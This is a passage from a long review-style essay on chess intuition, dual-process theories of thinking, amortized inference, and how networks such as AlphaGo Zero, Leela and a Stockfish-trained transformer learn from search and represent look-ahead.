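Practice in a misleading environment can even strengthen a false intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, every game ends in a definite result, and serious players put in thousands of hours. Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. Most games soon reach new positions, so their claim must mean that these positions consist of familiar parts, which is usually true. Holding and Reynolds's semi-random positions were an exception, and the stronger players' advantage there did not come from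 their memory for the position.

Whether a master's intuition counts as good also depends on what it is compared with. Klein's tradition compares experts with the best of their colleagues, while Kahneman's compares them with the best available formula or model. A grandmaster's first idea may be excellent for a human player and still be worse than a chess engine's move.

A player's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is correct or comes from a crude rule of thumb. According to Kahneman and Klein, the two feel the same, and people are rarely aware of where their thoughts come from.

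### Do the properties belong together?

Researchers have attached many properties to the two kinds of thinking, and the list below gives only some of them. Evans and Stanovich separate the properties that define each kind from those that usually accompany it. They prefer the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism in the brain, and they think there are many.

| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
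|---|---|---|
| Defining | Needs no working memory | Needs working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Mental simulation |
| Usual | Fast | Slow |
| Usual | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Usual | Parallel | Serial |
| Usual | Associative | Follows rules |
| Usual | Biased answers | Correct answers |

Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person uses it. An autonomous process, once triggered, runs to completion whether or not the person wants it to. Mental simulation requires keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one, which Evans and Stanovich call decoupling. A chess player has to do this when picturing the board three moves ahead.

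Critics object that these properties don't reliably occur together. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) restate an argument they had made earlier that year about four of them: whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that the four correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear with little effort or awareness, but does so intentionally and can stop at will. Melnikoff and Bargh also consider the individual properties incoherent, and conclude that psychologists should stop dividing the mind in two.

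Experiments on reasoning have also weakened the supposed link between fast answers and wrong ones. In 2017 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer logical problems under a tight deadline while holding something else in memory, then let them reconsider. Many gave the correct answer the first time, and with confidence, even when a wrong answer was tempting. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys traces the division between effortless and effortful thought to antiquity, but he objects to the further assumption that each kind of thinking produces answers the other can't. If intuition can produce a logical answer, a correct answer is not evidence that the person deliberated.

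Evans and Stanovich had already conceded most of the list to earlier critics in 2013, writing that only the defining properties have to hold and that the others are correlates that appear under particular conditions. They described the belief that a fast process must be Type 1 as a common mistake about their theory. In 2018 they, De Neys and two others made the same defence in a letter against Melnikoff and Bargh, whom they accused of attacking a view that current theorists had already rejected.

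Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining property that correlates with no others yields no predictions, so a theory consisting only of that property is empty. They also quoted articles in which the letter's signatories still described Type 1 thinking as fast, effortless and automatic all at once.

The rejoinder succeeds against the signatories' claim in the letter that the theory doesn't require any correlation at all. It is less effective against the 2013 article, in which Evans and Stanovich expect the other properties to accompany the defining ones often but not always. That claim is weak, but an experiment could show it to be false. On either reading, measuring one property of a thought doesn't establish that it has another.

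Most of the chess evidence measures speed, but fast thinking can still be Type 2. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, a blitz player who calculates quickly is doing Type 2 thinking, because calculation requires holding imagined positions in working memory. A master who runs through a forced exchange without effort or awareness is harder to classify, because the process looks autonomous but involves future moves. Anthony and colleagues' analogy assumes that speed, automaticity and the absence of look-ahead go together in people, but dual-process theory, in the form its defenders still hold, doesn't guarantee that they do.

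### Reusing earlier answers

A player who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, all the information needed to find the best move in any position, but still has to compute it. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) distinguishes potential knowledge, which a person could derive from the information they have, from realized knowledge, which they have already computed. Someone who knows the axioms of mathematics has potential knowledge of every theorem that follows from them, but still has to work out each proof. Amortization spreads this work across questions by reusing what a person computed for one to help answer others.

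Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term "amortized inference" for a class of computer algorithms that do some computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked whether people do the same. Most models of human reasoning at the time were memoryless, meaning they worked out every answer from scratch, even when a question was repeated. People plainly don't reason this way. Gershman and Goodman give the example of a well-known photograph that looks like random blotches until the viewer makes out a Dalmatian, after which the viewer sees the dog immediately.

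Gershman and Goodman studied whether people reuse the answer to one question as part of a different, harder one, rather than simply remembering it when the same question is repeated. They described an army in which an enemy was bribing officers. The general at the top defected with a probability of 0.5. Every other officer defected with a probability of 0.7 if his superior did and 0.3 if his superior stayed loyal. Participants learned whether some officers had defected and judged whether another had.

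The answer to one question can be reused to answer another. Suppose a captain has two subordinates and both have defected. By the rules of probability, the chance that the captain has defected is 0.84. Now suppose a second captain is also known to have defected, and the question is whether the general has. The chance is 0.80, which can be calculated using the earlier 0.84. Someone who had wrongly put the first captain's chance at 0.6 and reused that number would get 0.73. If people reuse their answers, each person's errors on the first question should carry over to the second.

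In the experiment, 146 people answered six such questions. Half of them saw the simpler question before the harder one that contained it, and the other half saw it afterwards. Gershman and Goodman calculated what each person's answer to the harder question would be if they had reused their answer to the simpler one, and compared this with their actual answer. The correlation was 0.28 when the simpler question came first and −0.11 when it came later. Neither group showed a correlation on a similar hard question that didn't contain the simpler one.

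The difference between the two correlations is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.28 means that reuse accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in people's answers. In a second experiment, participants only had to choose quickly between "defect" and "loyal". Those who had already answered the simpler question sped up more on the harder one, as expected if retrieving a result is quicker than recomputing it.

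Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, found the same kind of carry-over when people judged what a scene was likely to contain. The first question affected the answer to the second only if the two were related. The researchers also gave some participants an additional mental task, and the results suggest that people store a summary of an earlier conclusion rather than all the possibilities they considered. A chess player who remembers that an exchange is bad for White, but not the lines that proved it, has stored such a summary.

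Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, review related evidence from mental arithmetic, imagery and planning. The laboratory experiments all test reuse within a single session, a few minutes after the first answer. They show that people can reuse computations, but not that a chess master's judgement consists of reused computations.

### Fitting a fast function to a slow one

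Amortized search applies the same idea to choosing moves. In its general form, the method chooses a fast function's settings so that the function's answers are as close as possible, on average, to the answers a search would give:

θ* = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>s∼P</sub> [ D( search(s), f<sub>θ</sub>(s) ) ]

Here s is a position, and P is the distribution of positions, or how often each kind occurs. The fast function is f, and θ denotes its settings, such as the weights in a network. The divergence D is zero when two answers agree and grows as they move apart. E is the average over positions, and θ* denotes the settings with the lowest average divergence.

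In a position with three legal moves, suppose a search gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the fast function gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A common choice of divergence multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the function's, then adds the results:

D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.20

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this number over many positions at once. Because the same weights are used for every position, the function will usually do worse on any particular position than settings chosen for that position alone. *Hybrid predictive coding* (2023), a paper on perception, calls this shortfall the amortization gap.

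Whether the method saves anything depends on how often its user will need an answer. Let N be the number of searches used for training, C<sub>s</sub> the cost of one search, C<sub>t</sub> the cost of training and C<sub>f</sub> the cost of one forward pass. Searching afresh for each of n decisions costs n × C<sub>s</sub>. Amortizing costs N × C<sub>s</sub> + C<sub>t</sub> in advance and then n × C<sub>f</sub>. The two are equal when

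n = (N × C<sub>s</sub> + C<sub>t</sub>) / (C<sub>s</sub> − C<sub>f</sub>)

If each of 100,000 training searches uses as much computation as 10,000 forward passes, and training uses as much as 100 million, the total is equivalent to 1.1 billion forward passes. Each later decision takes one forward pass instead of a search, which saves 9,999 passes, so the method matches the total computation of searching every time after about 110,000 decisions. After a million decisions, it has used about a ninth as much.

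Most of that initial computation goes into the training searches. Ruoss and colleagues' data set contains 15.3 billion evaluations, which cover roughly 500 million positions at about 30 legal moves each. Their network would therefore have to choose about 500 million moves, enough for one side in some 13 million games, before it had saved as much searching as its training data required.

A learner who would have done the searches anyway breaks even sooner. A chess player calculates to win the current game, and any lesson for later games is a by-product. If the training searches are not counted, the example breaks even after only 10,000 decisions, or 250 games of 40 moves. The formula assumes that the fast answers are as good as the slow ones, which they seldom are. It also ignores the value of saving time, although a player with ten seconds left may need a quick answer above all else.

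### What amortization predicts

An amortized answer should be fast and should be good in familiar kinds of position. Its errors should cluster in rare kinds, because the function is chosen to minimize average divergence. Suppose a common type of position makes up half of all those a player meets and has a divergence of 0.20, while a rare type makes up one in a thousand and has a divergence of 2. Correcting the rare type completely would lower the average by 0.002, but reducing the divergence on the common type from 0.20 to 0.19 would lower it by 0.005. If the function can't do both, minimizing the average favors the small improvement on the common type over correcting the large error on the rare one.

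These errors follow a pattern, because the function learns short cuts that work for the usual cases. Dasgupta's thesis illustrates this with judgements of probability. Suppose someone often has to judge how likely a hypothesis is, given evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the starting chance is 50 per cent, the evidence raises it to 80 per cent. If the starting chance is always between 40 and 60 per cent, the correct answer lies between 73 and 86 per cent, so a person who ignores the starting chance and always answers 80 is never far wrong. But if the starting chance is 5 per cent, the correct answer is 17 per cent, and the short cut is wrong by more than 60 percentage points.

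Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues tested this in *A theory of learning to infer* (2020) by changing the mix of questions people faced. Depending on the mix, people gave too little weight to either the prior probability or the evidence. This supports the theory more strongly than the carry-over between two questions does, because it shows people adapting to a whole distribution of questions, as the general formula requires.

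Saariluoma's chess players tended to prefer a familiar checkmate to a shorter one. We would expect this if their first idea came from a function fitted to ordinary games.

Adding search should help most where the fast answer is least reliable. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), a review of vision research, suggests that slower inference should improve on amortized inference when the situation is new, when the input is ambiguous, and when accuracy matters enough to justify the time. This would explain why weaker chess players gained most from extra minutes in tactical positions. A fast answer that averages over similar-looking positions will tend to miss the one unusual reply that matters.

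A change in the rules should also distinguish search from stored answers. Search can use the new rules at once, but stored answers still reflect the old rules until the player relearns them. If stalemate became a win for the side that delivers it, a grandmaster could calculate correctly in the first game and still have poor instincts about endgames for months.

Most of these predictions don't distinguish amortization from chunking theory, which also predicts quick, good moves in positions made of familiar patterns and difficulty in other positions. Amortization differs in predicting that the errors of a stored answer should reflect the errors of the computation behind it, which Gershman and Goodman tested with army officers. In chess, if a player has always stopped calculating too early in a certain type of endgame, their first impressions of it should be wrong in the same direction as their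 old calculations. Testing this would require records of how individual players analysed positions years earlier.

### Is intuition stored search?

Amortization concerns where a fast answer comes from, while dual-process theory concerns how a person produces it, and the two distinctions don't always match. A player who spends a minute trying to remember a line prepared at home is retrieving the result of an old search, but slowly and with effort. Someone who immediately thinks "10 cents" when given the bat-and-ball problem has an answer that no earlier calculation produced. A player's first idea can therefore be intuitive in every psychological sense without being the stored result of a search.

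Some skills do seem to develop by storing results. The psychologist Gordon Logan, whom Dasgupta quotes, argued that novices begin with a slow but sufficient general method and remember particular solutions as they go. Their performance becomes automatic when they can retrieve a solution in one step. For example, a chess player who has worked out several times how to win with a king and pawn against a king can recall the solution instead.

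But players also learn without calculating. Losing repeatedly with an exposed king can teach someone to dislike such positions. Computer scientists call the machine equivalent model-free learning, in which a program adjusts its estimates from results alone. Dasgupta counts even this as amortization in a broad sense, but it isn't amortized search, because the learner did no search whose results it could store.

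Studies of practice suggest that much of what a player knows comes from other people. In 2005 Charness and colleagues asked two large groups of tournament players how they had spent their time on chess. Hours spent in serious solitary study predicted ratings better than tournament play or formal coaching did, although all three were related to skill. In Gobet and Campitelli's 2007 survey of Argentinian players, practice with others, which includes playing games, was at least as closely related to rating as practice alone. Some players also needed several times as much practice as others to reach master level, so hours of practice can't fully explain skill.

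Neither survey measured how much players calculated, and solitary study includes more than a player's own search. A player studying alone typically goes through published games, often with a master's comments. Guessing each move before looking at the master's comes close to the general formula above, except that the target comes from someone else's search. A beginner who reads that rooks belong on open files, by contrast, gets a rule that applies in thousands of positions without having examined any of them. Applying the rule takes conscious effort at first and may become automatic later.

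People also see too few positions to learn as Ruoss and colleagues' network did. The network trained on 500 million positions, while the 10,000 hours that Kahneman and Klein cite for becoming a master would allow 200,000 searches at three minutes each. A player looks at dozens of positions during a search, but even a hundred per search would total only 20 million, and players spend many of those hours on other things. Either players learn far more from each position than the network did, or they depend heavily on knowledge that others have already summarized as rules, plans and model games.

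Cokely and Feltz (2014), in *Expert intuition*, conclude that outstanding intuition always rests on extensive deliberate practice, and that experience alone doesn't guarantee it. Deliberate practice can include calculation, guessing a master's moves and working with a coach. The resulting intuitions may all feel alike to the player. A master who rejects a move immediately may be relying on a calculation from last year, a childhood defeat or a sentence in a book, and usually can't tell which.

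## Training experiments: teaching a network the results of search

Chess players often can't tell where a quick judgement comes from, but researchers who train a neural network choose everything it learns from. They can train it only on the results of searches, then measure how well it plays without searching.

Anthony and colleagues trained a network on the results of search in the board game Hex, in the paper that likened a policy network to human intuition. They motivated their method with the claim that "humans learn by *thinking fast and slow*" but cited no research on how players improve. None of their 21 references is a study of chess expertise, and the two works of psychology, one by Evans and one by Kahneman, deal with reasoning in general. Their experiments can show that the method works for a machine, but the claim about people needs other evidence.

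### The loop of expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues call the network the apprentice and the tree search the expert. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current network plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from them.
2. A tree search analyses each position.
3. The network trains on the results until its move probabilities resemble the search's.
4. The search uses the new network to guide its next analyses.

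A network that imitates a fixed expert can rarely become much stronger than that expert. In expert iteration, the expert is a search guided by the network, so improving the network also makes the expert stronger.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search runs 10,000 simulations, of which 6,000 begin with the first move, 3,000 with the second and 1,000 with the third. Dividing by the total gives targets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce this quantity, averaged over many positions:

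loss = −Σ<sub>a</sub> [ n(s,a) / n(s) ] × ln π(a|s)

Here n(s,a) is the number of simulations that began with move a in position s, n(s) is the total, and π(a|s) is the network's probability for the move. A network that gave the three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would have a loss of 1.29. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, reached when π(a|s) equals n(s,a)/n(s) for every move. The difference, 0.39, is the divergence that amortized search minimizes. Because the same weights serve every position, adjusting them also changes the network's choices in similar, unsearched positions.

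In the next search, the network's probability p for a move gives that move a bonus:

bonus = 100 × p / (n + 1)

where n is the number of times the search has already tried the move. Each simulation follows the move with the highest score, which combines the bonus, the average result so far and a term that favours neglected moves. With p = 0.6, the bonus is 60 before the first visit, 0.6 after 99 visits and 0.06 after 999. The average result can't exceed 1, so the first simulations go almost entirely where the network points. After several hundred visits, a difference of ten percentage points in the results of two moves can outweigh the bonus. Anthony and colleagues liken this to a person who corrects a poor intuition by looking ahead.

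They also sharpened the network's probabilities before using them in the search. With their setting, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become more than 0.99 for the first move and almost 0 for the others, so the early simulations depended even more on the network's top move than in the example.

### What the network learned in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. Their first expert was plain Monte Carlo tree search, with random games and 10,000 simulations per move. It analysed 100,000 positions, each from a different game.

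"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" compares a network trained on the search's visit counts with one trained only on the move the search finally chose. The first was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57 per cent against the second. Visit counts contain more information about how much a choice matters. If a search divides its visits 5,050 to 4,950 between two moves, it has found almost no difference between them, but a target that names only the winner treats the other as a mistake. With visit counts, the penalty for preferring the wrong move is large only when the search had a clear preference.

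Training on another 300,000 positions, taken from the network's own games, added 120 points. The network then won 87 of 162 games (54 per cent) against the search it had learned to imitate, a margin that chance could explain. On this evidence, a single pass through the network could replace 10,000 simulations without a measurable loss of strength. An earlier team had tried something similar with Atari video games and 800,000 searched moves, but their network fell well short of the search.

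The search in this experiment was easy to equal, however, because it judged positions by random play, which is a crude method. The match may also have made the players look closer in strength than they were. Its 162 games are twice the number of cells on the board, which suggests that each side played every opening move once. Many opening moves in Hex nearly decide the game, so giving both sides the same openings pulls the match towards an even score.

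The network was far more useful for guiding the search than for replacing it. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, so plain search could run about twice as many simulations in the same time. But doubling the simulations gave plain search a score of only 56 per cent against the version with the original number. Guidance added about 600 Elo points, compared with about 40 from doubling.

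Anthony and colleagues then ran the whole loop, and the networks improved steadily from round to round. Later networks outplayed the complete search programs from earlier rounds. They also learned faster and became stronger than networks trained by a standard method that adjusts the policy from game results without search. Adding a value network improved them further. The final program won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 iterations a move, and 59 per cent when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer, stronger version of MoHex was not available for testing.

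Search also adds less as the network improves. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) compared networks from different stages of training with and without 800 simulations of tree search. Search added 481 Elo points to a network from early in training, 244 to one from halfway through and 171 to the final one. The first and last of these gains correspond to expected scores of 94 and 73 per cent against the same network without search.

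Some of that decline may reflect the small board. When both players approach perfect play, the opening move decides more games and search has fewer errors to correct. On a 13×13 board, search still gave a fully trained network an extra 269 points.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed much the same method for the board game Go. Earlier versions of its program AlphaGo had begun by learning from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play, according to DeepMind (2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion.

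AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its training examples as triples, which contain a position, the search's move probabilities and the result of the game. Training reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) × ln p(a)

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's forecast, π(a) is the search's share of visits for a move and p(a) is the network's probability. If the network forecasts 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is 0.64. If π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second is 0.94.

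Only the second term trains the network directly on the output of a search. The first term trains it on the results of games, but the players in those games used search, so a good forecast still reflects how well a searching player does from the position. The network's "intuition" therefore comes from both search outputs and game results, without any human games.

A program that learns from its own searches could reinforce its own mistakes. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and the next network will learn to ignore it too. AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search. In the version that Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues used for Hex, noise made up a quarter of the mixture, so a move with a probability of 0.001 that drew noise of 0.08 would enter the search at about 0.02. The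 original Hex program instead tried every available move at least once.

The Go experiment was also much larger. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their program. AlphaGo Zero's network had 79 layers, and during training a new version replaced the old one only after beating it.

Yet the network was far weaker without search. The complete program had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds a move, while the network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would score about five points in a million games. Nobody can measure such a score directly, and the ratings depend on a chain of programs of intermediate strength. Still, the network clearly fell short of the search, unlike in the first Hex experiment, where it equalled a fixed search that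 used random playouts. In Go the network was part of the search, so improving the network also strengthened the player it was trained to match.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) used AlphaZero to extend the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### Learning from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues asked the narrower question of how much of an existing engine's search a network can absorb. They trained their network to predict Stockfish's evaluations but did not then use the network to improve Stockfish.

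| | Self-play search (AlphaZero, Leela) | Another engine's evaluations (Ruoss and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | The program's own games | Human games on Lichess |
| Targets | Visit counts and game results | Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move |
| Network's role in the search | Guides it | None |
| Next round | A stronger search supplies new targets | No further round |

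The largest network has 270 million weights. Given a position and a legal move, it assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100 per cent. Its estimate for the move is the average of this distribution, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

The network copied Stockfish well but not completely. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time per move as for the training data, was rated 2711. With that 412-point gap, Stockfish would be expected to score 91 per cent against the network. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network fully solved 95.4 per cent and Stockfish 99.8 per cent. Memory can't explain the network's puzzle score, because only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

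Larger networks came closer, but with diminishing returns. A network with 9 million weights had a rating of 2025, one with 136 million had 2259, and doubling the size again added only 40 points. When Ruoss and colleagues made the evaluations more accurate by giving Stockfish ten times as long for each move, the puzzle score of a smaller network trained on a tenth of the games stayed between 83 and 85 per cent. At that scale, the limit was how much the network could learn from the evaluations.

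A network's strength also depends on what it is trained to predict. With the same number of training examples, a network that learned Stockfish's evaluations was about 250 Elo points stronger than one that learned only Stockfish's preferred move. This is consistent with the advantage of visit counts in Hex. The best move alone doesn't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost a piece.

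Some of the network's failures come from the way Ruoss and colleagues set up the task. Its input shows the current board but not the earlier positions, so it can't detect when a move will allow a draw by repeating a position for the third time. Every forced checkmate also has the same training target, a 100 per cent chance of winning. The network therefore isn't trained to prefer mate in three to mate in five, and it may alternate between two winning plans without completing either. A program that searches avoids this problem by comparing how many moves each winning line takes.

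Ruoss and colleagues added rules for both problems. If the network and Stockfish both estimated a chance of winning above 99 per cent for each of the network's top five moves, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The "searchless" player therefore had some help from search, but only in games it had practically won. A strong human player who examined its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which neither rule addresses.

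### Is it grandmaster strength?

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as playing at grandmaster level because it reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, based on 174 blitz games. Blitz leaves human opponents little time to calculate, which favours a network that chooses moves without searching.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master". They point out that online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested such networks at classical time limits. Outside online play, they found only one reported result against a person. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2100. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game would win all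 five about one time in twenty, so this result can't distinguish a slightly stronger player from a grandmaster.

Lichess ratings also vary between networks of similar strength. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested a Leela policy network rated 2268 in a tournament of programs, close to the 2299 of Ruoss and colleagues' network. On Lichess it reached only 2099 in blitz, 2237 in rapid games, which are slower, and 2306 in the fastest games. Ruoss and colleagues' network had reached 2895 when it played only human opponents. The available results support master strength in fast games, but they don't establish how the networks would do against a grandmaster with two hours to think.

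### The newest Leela networks

Leela's developers have since improved what a single pass can do. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 191 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares relate to one another. Its design can reflect that a bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move, even though they are far apart. Ruoss and colleagues' network, by contrast, receives the board as one long row of symbols.

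Monroe and colleagues trained their network on a fixed set of self-play games that Leela generated in April 2024, searching 600 nodes per move. Reusing these games let them skip generating new ones, the part of the training loop that takes the most computation. The network learned to predict how the search had distributed its visits and the result of each game, and it became stronger than the network that had guided the search. In early tests, games generated with different types of network produced almost equally strong players, which suggested to them that the strength of the search matters much more than the design of the network inside it.

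They rated the new network on the same scale as Ruoss and colleagues.

| Player | Elo rating | Puzzles solved (%) | Computation per move (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network, one pass | 2374 | 93.5 | 7.6 |
| New Leela network, one pass per legal move | 2466 | 97.2 | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, one pass per legal move | 2299 | 94.2 | 427 |
| Older Leela network, one pass | 2096 | 82.1 | 12.5 |

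The new network, using a single pass, is 75 points stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' network, which uses one pass for every legal move. It also uses less than a fiftieth of the computation. The two networks differ in design as well as training data, so this comparison doesn't show that self-play search is a better source of training data than Stockfish. The older Leela network also learned from self-play, and it is rated about 200 points below the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

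A one-ply search, in which the new network evaluates the position after each legal move, adds another 92 points. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier report on the project, gives examples of such networks' play. In one, a network found the only move that reached a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't be driven back. In another, a network reproduced a famous long king march from a game by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. Selected examples are weak evidence of how often a network succeeds, but they show that a single pass can produce moves whose purpose lies far beyond the next ply.

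### A good guide and a good player

Training a network to copy a search may not be the best way to prepare it to play without searching. Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches between this training and the task.

The first concerns the targets. Visit counts record how often a search examined each move, and a search may have to examine a tempting move many times before finding its flaw. If a network suggests such a move to a search, the search can reject it, but a network playing alone may lose the game with it. The best move can also depend on whether the player searches. A sacrifice that wins only if the attacker finds five exact moves in a row is a good choice for a program that searches but a risky one for a network playing alone, which might miss one of them.

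The second is that the training positions come from games by players that search. A network playing without search is less accurate, so it reaches positions that those players would have avoided and that are less common in its training data. Anthony and colleagues had reduced this problem in Hex by taking training positions from the network's own games.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove both mismatches. They trained a Leela network of the new type for about 2,000 more steps, having it play itself without search and learn from the outcomes. Its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its success at finding mate in four rose from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. If the mismatches were the main reason that networks fall short of search, correcting them should have helped more. However, 2,000 steps is little training, and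 more might improve the results.

The study also shows that puzzle scores can mislead. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Similarly, Ruoss and colleagues' network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search (95.4 per cent against 95.6), but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. A puzzle has one clearly winning move, while most positions in a game call for small choices, and a player has to get dozens of these right in a row. A player that chose a sound move 98 times in 100 would still make at least one mistake in more than half of its 40-move games.

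When the original Leela network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice in 71 per cent of cases. A search that examined only the network's top two moves would therefore have considered the solution in most of these cases. The network narrows thirty or so moves to a short list very reliably, but it is less reliable at ranking the moves on that list. Sandmann and colleagues trace some of these errors to the network's last layers, which often replace a winning sacrifice with a safer move.

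### What search still adds

Search improved every network in these experiments. The ratings below come from different games and groups of opponents, so only the gain within each row is meaningful.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Search per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | 3055 | 5185 | 5 seconds | 2130 |
| Final Hex network (9 × 9 board, 2019) | 0 | 171 | 800 simulations | 171 |
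| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela (chess, 2024 test) | 2292 | 2858 | 400 simulations | 566 |
| Small self-play network (chess, 2026) | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 simulations | 1593 |

The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), whose program trained for two and a half days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. Its network has 6.3 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as Leela's newest. The gain of nearly 1,600 points is probably larger than Leela's would be under the same test, because a small network leaves more errors for search to correct and 100,000 simulations is 250 times the search in the two rows above. If the program's rating scale is even roughly comparable with FIDE's, the result shows that a network that a strong club player would easily beat can guide a search to a rating far beyond any human's.

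Monroe and colleagues measured how much a better network helps once search is running, though they did not rate their newest network with and without search on one scale. They played 2,000 games at each of three time limits between Leela with the new network and Leela with the older one. The new network's advantage was 112 points at the shortest limit, 111 at twice that limit and 105 at four times. In single-pass play, its advantage was 278 points. Search made up for more than half of the older network's weakness, but quadrupling the search time hardly reduced the remaining gap.

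With networks of the new type, Leela has won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship against fields that included Stockfish, and it beat Stockfish in the final of one of them. Stockfish still leads, with 3652 points to Leela's 3444, on the rating list that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites for 19 April 2026. Both programs search before every move, but Stockfish uses a much faster and simpler network than Leela's and examines far more positions.

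## Inside trained networks: look-ahead in a single pass

Leela's policy network plays strongly without searching, although in a single pass it can't make a move on the board and evaluate the resulting position. Its layers might be doing any of three things.

A trained chess network might choose a move by matching patterns, using rules such as "if a knight can attack the king and queen at once, move it there", which need only the current board. It might use learned look-ahead, in which some layers represent a possible later move and others use that information to choose the present one. Or it might search by representing several lines of play, evaluating where each one leads, and choosing the first move of the best line.

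Playing strength can't distinguish these possibilities, because a large enough stock of patterns could produce the same moves as a search. Researchers have to examine the network's computation. To show learned look-ahead, they need to find information about a later move inside the network and show that disturbing it changes the current move. To show search, they also need evidence that the network represents competing lines, including the opponent's replies, and selects a move by comparing them.

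### Reading and changing a network

Leela's network suits this work because it represents each square of the board separately. The version most of these researchers examined has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It holds 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer revises them. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which are components that carry information between squares. In any position, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention values, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information each square receives from every other.

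Researchers use three main methods to study the activations:

- **Probing** tests whether the activations contain a piece of information. Researchers record them in thousands of positions and train a small, simple program to predict something from them, such as the player's next move but one. If the program succeeds in new positions, the information is present in a form that is easy to read, but the network may not use it.
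- **Ablation** tests whether the network needs a component. Researchers set the component's output to zero and see how the network's choice changes.
- **Activation patching** is a more selective test. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical positions, copy the activations at one square and layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If its choice changes, those activations carried something important about the difference between the two positions.

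### The third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply these methods to look-ahead in a strong chess network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they studied puzzles in which one move wins and the best line is at least three plies long. They numbered both sides' moves in order, so the first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

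The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. To find positions that probably require look-ahead, they discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the main network failed, since there would be no reason to expect it to represent the winning line in them. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) remained, many of which involve a sacrifice. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent of the original set.

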